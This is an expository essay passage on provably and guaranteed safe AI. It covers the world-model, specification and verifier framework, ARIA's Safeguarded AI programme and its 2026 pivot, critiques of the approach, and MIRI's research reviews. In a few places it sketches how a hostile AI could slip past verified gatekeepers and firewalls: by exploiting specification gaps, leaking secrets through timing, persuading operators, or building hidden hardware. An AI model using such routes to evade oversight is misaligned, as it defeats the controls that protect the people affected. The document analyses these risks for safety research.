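In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) also accepts a limit on the probability of harm. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, worked at the British agency that funds a research programme on these ideas.

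Their proposal has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes how well the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

In the formal definition, the AI is a policy π, a rule that chooses each action based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. The world model m gives the probability of each possible result of each action in each state. The specification ψ assigns the policy and the model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of avoiding an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in an agreed range, for example above 0.98.

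This definition does not depend on how the AI works inside. An opaque network could propose plans, and a verifier could check each plan before anyone carried it out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They suggest that a model of the world may likewise be easier to understand than an AI that acts in it.

The model can list a range of things that a person might do, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe for all of them. A model for a self-driving car might assume that a pedestrian could move in any direction at up to three metres a second. This is much easier than predicting where the pedestrian will go, but a car that had to be safe for every such movement would hardly move on a busy street.

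A specification also differs from the utility functions in the older theory because it must be possible to satisfy completely. An AI that maximizes paperclips can always make one more, whereas an AI that has to keep a risk below 2 percent can stop once the risk is that low. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to work this way because an AI that keeps pushing a measurement higher tends to exploit any gap between the measurement and what people meant by it.

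They grade each component from weak to strong. Each column below has its own scale, so level 4 in one column isn't equivalent to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
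| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with some made by people | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully checked | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomized tests from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with physical law | Logical rules that use learned concepts | Automated attacks, based on the system's outputs |
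| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people check part by part | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every situation | The same search, directed at likely failures first |
| 8 | | | A search with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
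| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier of at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. One system may combine several levels of world model, such as a precise physical model of its sensors and a rougher model of the people around it.

Strong specifications are hard to write because they have to define words like "harm". An appendix suggests a causal definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor chooses a treatment that leaves a patient with a score of 0.4, when another would have given 0.9. The doctor has caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.3. The formula is precise, but someone still has to choose the default, which here means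 deciding what outcome patients are entitled to expect.

### A valid certificate for an unsafe plant

Suppose an AI controls a chemical plant. In the world model, the plant overheats with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, whatever has happened before. The specification requires the risk over 100 steps to be at most 2 percent. The verifier calculates

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 percent, and issues a certificate.

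Now suppose the real plant has a valve that sticks, which also causes overheating, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step. The engineers didn't know about the valve, so the model leaves it out. The true risk over 100 steps is

1 − (0.9999 × 0.999)^100 ≈ 0.104,

or about 10 percent, five times the limit. The certificate is still valid, since every line of the calculation is correct and the plant in the model does meet the specification. But the real plant is unsafe.

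Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a correction for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property that is certain in the model will hold in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the plant to meet its 2 percent limit, ε can be no more than about 1 in 10,000. Showing this empirically with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 steps without an error. The engineers must therefore still test the model, even though a proof can reduce the need to test the AI.

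The correction also makes the argument about accumulating error relevant again. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the formula guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of success over 10,000 steps, and almost no chance over 100,000. A proof about the AI's own reasoning, which Yudkowsky wanted, would avoid this accumulation, but the world can differ from a model at any step.

Errors may also be more frequent than past experience suggests. A capable AI searching for the cheapest way to run the plant may settle on unusual combinations of heat and pressure because the model wrongly rates them as safe.

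Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the plant for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a simpler backup controller if any appear. A certificate could also expire after a fixed time unless the AI passes a new verification. These are sensible precautions against faults that develop slowly, but the model still has to include any fault that could cause an explosion before the monitor can react.

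### Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the similar phrase "provably beneficial" for a different idea, an AI that serves a person's preferences without knowing for certain what they are. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* that makes this idea precise. A person and an AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it, so the AI has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

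Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the owner would be upset, which is worth −10. Throwing the box out has an expected value of 2, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the robot asks first, the owner will stop it whenever the papers matter, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot asks because doing so best serves its own goal.

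The proof depends on assumptions about the owner. If the owner gives the wrong answer 40 percent of the time, asking is worth only 2, the same as going ahead without permission. The robot must also remain uncertain, because once it is sure that the owner wants the papers gone, it gains nothing by asking, even if it is mistaken.

This approach offers one answer to the problem that an agent with stable goals resists correction. The robot's goal is always to satisfy its owner, so it can treat a correction as information about that goal rather than an attempt to change it. Yudkowsky's proof was meant to show that an AI would preserve a given goal function, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware is meant to prevent harm whatever the AI's goals are.

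Russell's idea can also fit within guaranteed safe AI. The specification could require the AI to benefit the person, and the world model would then have to describe how people's choices reflect their preferences. That description could be wrong, just as a model of a chemical plant could be.

### The two ideals side by side

| | Provably Friendly AI | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Property to prove | The AI, given its beliefs, tries to maximize a goal function and preserves this whole property | The AI's effects stay within a specification, or break it with at most a stated probability |
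| Object of the proof | The AI's own reasoning | The AI together with a model of its surroundings |
| Assumptions | The axioms are sound and the processor works as described | The same, and the world model is accurate enough |
| Source of the proof | The designers at first, then the AI for each rewrite | Largely other AI systems, with a simple program to check the result |
| Self-modification | Every successor must have the same property | A changed program needs a new certificate, or the specification forbids the change |
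| Possible failures | A bad goal, false beliefs, or faulty axioms or hardware | A bad specification, a wrong world model, or a faulty checker or hardware |

Guaranteed safe AI aims to provide the guarantee about the world that Yudkowsky disclaimed in 2010. In Goertzel's terms, it seeks physical Friendliness, at least for the effects that its specification covers.

Goertzel had doubted that this was possible, partly because physics may be revised, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his warning. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions. They also recognize the more practical difficulty that even with a perfect theory of physics, no one could determine whether a molecule is poisonous without detailed facts about human cells.

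The newer proposals mostly set goal stability aside. Their formal definition describes how the AI acts without referring to a goal. An AI could change its goal repeatedly and keep its certificate, as long as the verified policy covered everything it then did. Engineers who replaced the AI with a new program would need a new certificate, but they wouldn't have to show that the two programs had the same goal.

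Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because an outside checker examines each generation and no program has to trust its successor's proofs. The people who rely on the checker assume that its proof system is sound, much as they would with Payor's chocolate program.

But the checker protects people only from programs that run on hardware it controls. In a 2024 online discussion, a critic imagined an AI that builds its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem. The designs he had in mind for lasting safety would require every AI to run on a single proved infrastructure, and he thought the most dangerous period would come before that infrastructure existed.

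### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

That discussion followed a long critique of both papers by Andrew Dickson. His central objection was that proofs apply to symbols, while the worst dangers from AI involve the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis Dickson cited, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

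He expected biology to be much harder. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations followed a very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a new virus might do its damage over years. A model also needs data about its starting state. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would take over a million petabytes.

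Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had a simpler safeguard in mind. A machine that makes DNA could be built to make only sequences with a digital signature from an official body, and to erase its secret keys if anybody tampered with it. The machine wouldn't have to work out whether a sequence is dangerous, and its engineers would have to prove only that it never makes an unsigned one.

This is a much more plausible use of proof, but it is more modest than the proposal in the 2023 paper, in which design programs would release only what was "provably safe for humans". The people who grant the signatures must also judge whether a sequence is dangerous. If they approve a dangerous one by mistake, the machine will make it without breaking any rule.

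Omohundro also rejected the idea that a proof requires a complete simulation. Consider a weight that bounces on a spring without friction. Its energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

never changes, where m is the weight's mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If E is 1 joule and k is 200 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of the resting point. A simulation would have to run forever to show this.

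Another participant doubted that anything as neat exists for a mind made of neural networks. Omohundro accepted that nobody could predict an intelligent system in detail, but he thought people could still confine it within limits that are proven to hold. This works when the limits are physical or digital, like a locked door. It's unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI that gives advice, since advice is only useful if it influences people.

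Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 percent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Omohundro proposed writing engineers' design rules in Lean, so that an AI could prove that its bridge follows them. One critic answered that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably find a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, but argued that this made better formal models more necessary.

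His own example of such an attack, Rowhammer, also shows how hard it is to make a model complete. An attacker can change the contents of some memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there, so even a fully verified program could fail. Engineers can add this effect to their models now that they know about it, but a more capable attacker might find an effect they don't know about.

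Dickson also raised an objection about trust. Even if a proof shows that a design is safe, a buyer still has to know that the machine matches the design, with no hidden connection or faulty part. He expected this to require intensive and continuous inspection. Omohundro proposed tamper detection and digital records of where each part came from, which would reduce the work, but somebody would still have to inspect the factory where the records begin.

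### The debate after 2024

Some safety researchers doubt that the framework makes the problem easier. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that its proponents haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit", because they must now show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining particular threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They argued that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over a safety claim with unstated assumptions, but the explicit assumptions can still be false.

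They also argued that an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is less convincing, because to cause a disaster, an AI has to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan the AI might choose.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, compares present doubts with a famous 1979 attack on formal verification, which in his view set computer science back by decades. The comparison is fair for ordinary software, which still has many bugs that a proof would have prevented. It doesn't help much with the dispute about world models, since most programs can be usefully specified without describing human bodies or societies.

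*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." They wrote that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works. So Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of proofs about AI goals, still did not share the newer programme's hope for proofs about the world.

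By 2026 the term "world model" was also common outside this debate. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, uses it for an AI system's internal representation of its environment. This representation may help the AI plan, but also using it to verify the plan would be risky. If the representation wrongly treats a frozen lake as solid ground, the AI will plan a route across the ice and the verifier will approve it. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier's model can be separate from the AI's own and should be open to human inspection.

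### Narrow and general uses

The objections apply to some parts of the two papers more than others. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples range from translating a program into another language to stabilizing the Earth's climate. For the translation, the specification can require the new program to give the same results as the old one, and the world model is little more than a list of the inputs the program may receive and the attacks it may face. Stabilizing the climate would require a model of the whole planet and a definition of a healthy ecosystem.

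Dickson's points about simulating bodies and collecting data on brains are strong objections to general guarantees, such as a promise that a chatbot will never harm anyone, but they hardly matter for a login system that must reject people without the right password. The difficulty of defining harm is also mainly a problem for general guarantees. Systems like self-driving cars fall between these extremes. Engineers can state that the car must not hit anyone even though they can't define what a pedestrian looks like, but the guarantee is only as good as their model of roads, sensors and people.

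The doubts about hardware also apply to narrow uses. Rowhammer can defeat a verified login system, and a buyer cannot easily confirm that a DNA machine contains the chips described in its proof. These are difficult engineering problems, but people can at least state them precisely, test particular devices, and correct the model when they find a new kind of attack.

Better theorem provers have strengthened the case for narrow uses most. When the specification and the model are simple, finding the proof may be most of the work, and AI can now do much of it. For general uses, Dickson expected AI to help much less with building the models than with finding the proofs. A faster prover would find the plant's certificate sooner, but it wouldn't reveal that the model leaves out a valve.

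Many narrow guarantees also don't automatically add up to a general one. Another participant in the 2024 discussion imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database and triggers an unknown bug. A proof can show that the program is secure and meets its specification. To show that the program never damages anything else, the proof would also have to cover every system it might contact, including their undiscovered faults. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to rebuild those systems with proofs of their own. That could work for databases but not for people, and an AI can also cause harm by persuading them.

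## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, a lead author on the 2024 guaranteed safe AI paper, designed the programme and was its first director. It started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to build AI systems that could act only within proved limits. By May 2026, ARIA had shifted its focus to better tools for formal proof and to ordinary software that comes with proofs.

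From the start, the programme did not promise a proof about AI in general. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) acknowledged that verifying a fully general AI might be impossible. He proposed instead using such an AI to write specifications for particular tasks, and then solutions that people could certify.

### The gatekeeper

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) argued that tests give little assurance about untested questions or about software that calls a model repeatedly in complicated ways. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every plausible starting condition.

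His solution was a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI act only if a checked certificate shows that it will stay within agreed limits. For a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification. The specification might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
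2. Developers adapt a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. The proof is the certificate.
4. A simple program, which people have verified separately, checks the certificate.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If the safety check fails, a backup controller takes over. It does the job less well, but it meets the specification in more situations.

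A certificate doesn't have to be a long proof. Suppose a pump is draining a flooded tank. Each minute the water falls by a centimetre with probability 2/3 or rises by a centimetre with probability 1/3, and the pump stops when the tank is empty. The tank overflows at 100 centimetres, and the water now stands at 90. An AI might propose a danger score for each level L:

V = 2^(L − 100).

The score is never negative, and it reaches 1 when the tank overflows. A rise of one centimetre doubles it and a fall halves it, so the average score a minute later is

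1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V.

Because the average score never goes up, the probability of ever reaching 1 can't exceed the starting score, which is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. The formula takes some ingenuity to find but can be checked in one line. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. The submartingale in the argument from accumulating error is the reverse, a score whose average never goes down. A team at the University of Birmingham works on certificates of this type, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. For systems too complicated to write the formula by hand, researchers can train a neural network to compute the score.

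Beyond safe power grids, Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and he modelled their choice as a game. He estimated that people expected this route to need 30 years of research and meanwhile earn 3 percent of the profit from unconstrained AI. On those terms, nobody would want to agree to it. A successful programme might change the perceived figures to 13 years and 6 percent, and in his model each player would then do best by cooperating, provided that the others did too. These numbers were assumptions in a deliberately simple model, but they show why a research agency cared about demonstrations, since a convincing one was supposed to change what the players believed.

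### What ARIA changed, and why

ARIA planned to give a single non-profit organization £18 million for the second step, adapting powerful models into controllers. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, according to the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. It then cancelled the grant before choosing a winner.

Dalrymple gave the reason in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the grant was meant to develop, and he told colleagues he would probably fund none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

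This reasoning is stronger for some of the cancelled work than for the rest. General-purpose models became much better at writing mathematics and finding proofs. But the grant was also meant to produce neural controllers with proved limits on their behavior, and a model that is good at finding proofs doesn't make another network easy to verify.

Early in 2026, ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, which would have used AI, with numerical guarantees, in the kinds of settings studied in the first phase. It let the first-phase projects finish. Nine teams had studied possible uses in that phase, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

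According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's main page for the programme, the demonstrations were meant to show a much less risky way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. That would have helped most if the riskiest kinds of AI had stayed out of general use, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had ruled this out. I find this reason more convincing than the first, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it and does much less good when anyone can get a similar AI without one.

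Dalrymple also stepped down as director and became a technical advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him. ARIA said that the move was his decision and that the tool-building contracts would not change.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis of May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for the change of direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She moved the £18 million to the tools and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme would now try to make society better able to withstand powerful AI, rather than settle how everyone deploys it.

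In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research portfolio to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". According to a note added to *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the old portfolio's remit continues in full and no active funding was affected, so the move looks administrative.

MIRI had also changed its strategy because time seemed short. It thought its own research was too slow, whereas ARIA cancelled its largest grant partly because it expected AI companies to do the same work anyway.

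### Why software came first

A world model is fairly easy to write for some narrow uses, such as a program that decides which network messages to accept. ARIA also wanted results quickly, and a team can test new software far sooner than a new way of running a power grid.

The other reason was urgency. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals in May 2026, cited a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, that had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair such faults, but an attacker needs only one that they have missed. A proof that a program never leaves its permitted behavior would rule out whole classes of faults at once.

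This argument covers only attacks that work by sending data to a program. ARIA estimates that these account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. The argument leaves out attacks that trick an employee into revealing a password, exploit badly configured systems, or tamper with a product before delivery.

Engineers had verified important software before, but it took years of work. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or one or two lines per person per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

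The American defence research agency DARPA tried such software in real vehicles between 2012 and 2017, in its HACMS project. Ammann's open letter in SoTA Letters, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, reports that the project's teams built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and that expert attackers could not break it. This is good evidence that proofs can be useful outside a laboratory, although the attackers were people without today's AI tools. Kathleen Fisher, who led the project, is now ARIA's chief executive.

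### Proofs that AI writes

Verified software would remain rare if proofs still took as much work as they did for seL4. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of the searching for proofs, while a small trusted program checks them, as Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed.

In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested this on 12,504 specifications. Ordinary language models received only the specification and had to write a program together with a proof that it was correct. ARIA reports their success rates in three languages:

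| Language | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The languages probably explain part of the difference, because Dafny sends many proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of them to be written out. Newer models would probably do better at all three. But the benchmark supplied the specification each time, and somebody would have to write one for a real product.

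Early in 2026, the team that develops Lean went beyond benchmark tasks. It used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. The result came with a proof that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x, not just the files that somebody has tested. Still, the equation covers less than one might think. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it perfectly. The equation also doesn't cover what the program does with a malicious file that its own compressor never produced, which is what an attacker would send.

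Mathematics shows the same trend. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean that reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Machine-checked proofs of long-open problems followed only two years later, in 2026.

None of these results comes with a labour figure comparable to seL4's 27 person-years, but ARIA's timetable shows that it is counting on verification taking far less labour than seL4 did. Under its £20 million call, teams typically of two to four people are to work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for one, and they spend the last week reviewing the attack and choosing a new target. Four people working for six weeks put in a little under half a person-year, enough to verify about 160 lines of code at the seL4 project's rate. ARIA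 wants production-quality components, and it expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing.

ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, more than the call had planned for. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has described their aims but has not yet reported any results. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026 and would have finished their first cycle in late October at the earliest. ARIA is still accepting proposals from other teams.

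A proof about source code can also fail to hold for the running program, because the compiler or the processor may introduce a fault. Engineers often can't extend the proof to the processor because nobody has described it mathematically. Its official description may be hundreds of pages of prose, ambiguous enough for two manufacturers to read it differently. ARIA hopes to extend proofs to both the compiler and the processor. It also suggests verifying proof checkers, since a mistake in one could make it accept any number of invalid proofs.

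### What is left of the 2024 plan

| Part of the 2024 plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Languages and software for models, specifications and certificates | Continues, with more money and a wider scope |
| Adapting powerful AI models into controllers with proved limits | Cancelled as a separate project |
| An AI system at work on a physical task, such as balancing a power grid | Possible later, after cybersecurity |
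| Ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks | Continues |
| Agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | No longer expected in time |

The gatekeeper is still a possible design. Ammann's list of later applications still includes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and she hopes working examples will change what people in AI safety think is achievable. The tools could be useful even if that never happens, because ARIA is making them free for anyone to build on.

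The programme also relies on progress in alignment that it does not aim to make. A proof checker removes the need to trust an AI's proofs, but people will also use AI to help write the models and specifications, where mistakes are much harder to catch. Ammann wrote that the benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She listed as an open question whether the programme should assume that the most capable models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

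### A verified firewall and the AI that wrote it

In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as a first demonstration. A firewall is a program that controls which messages may pass between two networks. Power grids and water systems that once had dedicated wires now often communicate over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

Suppose an AI writes a firewall for a pumping station, along with a proof that the firewall lets through only commands that carry the control room's digital signature. If the checker accepts the proof, and the compiler and hardware work as assumed, no unsigned command will get through. This holds whether the AI wanted to protect the town or flood it. The proof covers only the firewall, not the AI's goals or the next program it writes.

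A hostile AI could still exploit gaps in the specification. A firewall that blocked every command would satisfy this specification, and operators might not notice until they tried to shut off a pump in an emergency. Requiring every signed command to arrive within a second would prevent that, but the firewall could still leak secrets by varying its delays within that second. As AI takes over the proofs, people therefore have to examine the specifications more carefully. ARIA funds software that helps them do this by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions, and the red team serves the same purpose.

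A firewall can also confine an AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security ranked the verification of security properties ninth in importance among their priorities. They had in mind provable barriers to particular dangerous actions, such as an AI sending out data without permission. Such a barrier could work without anyone knowing the AI's goals. But if the AI persuaded an operator to sign a command to open the floodgates, the firewall would let the command through, as designed.

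## What the proof-based programme left to later research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation directed by Holden Karnofsky, was deciding whether to fill most of MIRI's funding gap, and it asked outside experts to judge MIRI's continuing work on the mathematics of reasoning agents. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months for the review. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for reasoning about proofs in HOL. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty and included an early, confidential version of logical induction.

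### The reviews of 2016

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Logical induction existed only as a talk, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research was supposed to make AI safer.

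Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether solving MIRI's research problems would reduce the risks from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did much better. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

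The harshest comments were about "Inductive Coherence", a forerunner of logical induction that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. One professor called the algorithm hopelessly slow and suspected that no program could tell how close an early answer was to the final one. An adviser thought the paper aimed at the wrong property, because an AI that overlooks a pattern can be safe if it is as uncertain as it should be, while an AI that meets the paper's standard may be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing time would correct it. Logical induction has the same weakness.

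The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000 instead. It gave the money partly because it distrusted its own judgment of such unusual research, and partly because MIRI had done so much to explain the problem of giving AI the right goals.

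The review covered only a sample of the programme and left out the tiling paper and the work on cooperating programs. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and wanted to avoid older papers Christiano might have collaborated on. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor ratings are weak evidence against the research, but its supporters still have no expert approval to cite.

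### Logical induction and a larger grant

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither of the two papers leading up to logical induction was compelling alone. One showed how to respect logical relations between statements, and the other showed how to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The obvious methods for the two tasks didn't work together, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

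The reception of logical induction partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind about MIRI. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives as a main reason a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher, described as generally regarded as outstanding. Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought the case was much stronger that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

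Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years, bringing the three grants to about $6.9 million. The grants show that a sceptical funder considered the research worth a gamble, but not that the mathematics had made any AI safer. The decisive new evidence in 2017 was one person's opinion of one result.

### The open problems, restated

MIRI's researchers also changed how they explained their work. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head and can affect only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can alter herself. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, but a real AI would be in Emmy's position.

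Demski and Garrabrant called their list of problems "largely a refactoring" of MIRI's 2014 agenda. They grouped goal stability with the problem of building any trustworthy successor or assistant, and considered it unsolved. Besides the Löbian obstacle, they described a procrastination paradox, which can trap an agent that trusts its future self without a good reason. If such an agent has to press a button eventually, it can leave the job to tomorrow's self every day and never press it.

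Researchers also used tiling to assess other safety proposals. A *quantilizer*, for example, chooses at random among the best-scoring few percent of a trusted set of actions, rather than taking the top-scoring action, whose score may be a mistake. If scores in the set are wrong by 0.01 on average, choosing from the best tenth overestimates the result by at most 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, on average. This limit is useful, but a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer. An engineer who relied on the method would have to worry about what happened after the first rewrite, so the question of tiling also applies to systems that don't use proofs.

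The paper also covers finding programs by search, which is closer to how companies train neural networks. Suppose a program must print only 1s, and printing a 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before printing a 0. As programs get longer, the longest such delay grows faster than any computable function, so no practical amount of testing can rule out a late 0 for every program of a given length. This argument depends on nobody being able to understand the code, so it supports efforts to understand trained networks at least as much as it supports the older mathematics.

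### Where the researchers went

The team that wrote much of this work left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored it, no longer expected significant results in time. Garrabrant and his colleagues planned to continue as independent researchers. In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not secured funding.

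Demski later became a research scientist at AFFINE. *Abram Demski*, a page from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, describes a project on when one logical inductor, representing human scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another, representing the progress of AI. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, lists a related use. If an AI could interfere with human decisions but would choose not to, it would be a mathematical model of an AI that accepts correction.

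Other mathematicians have continued work in the wider field. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, the organisation planned a five-day conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with about 35 places and logical induction among the topics. It also planned a broader meeting on the mathematics of alignment that August, for 150 to 200 people. Longterm Wiki lists Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, among the names for the August meeting's 2025 predecessor, and gives his new affiliation as Notadoctor.ai. The field is small, but it includes more people than the handful who worked on tiling in 2013.

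### Goertzel's other route to stable goals

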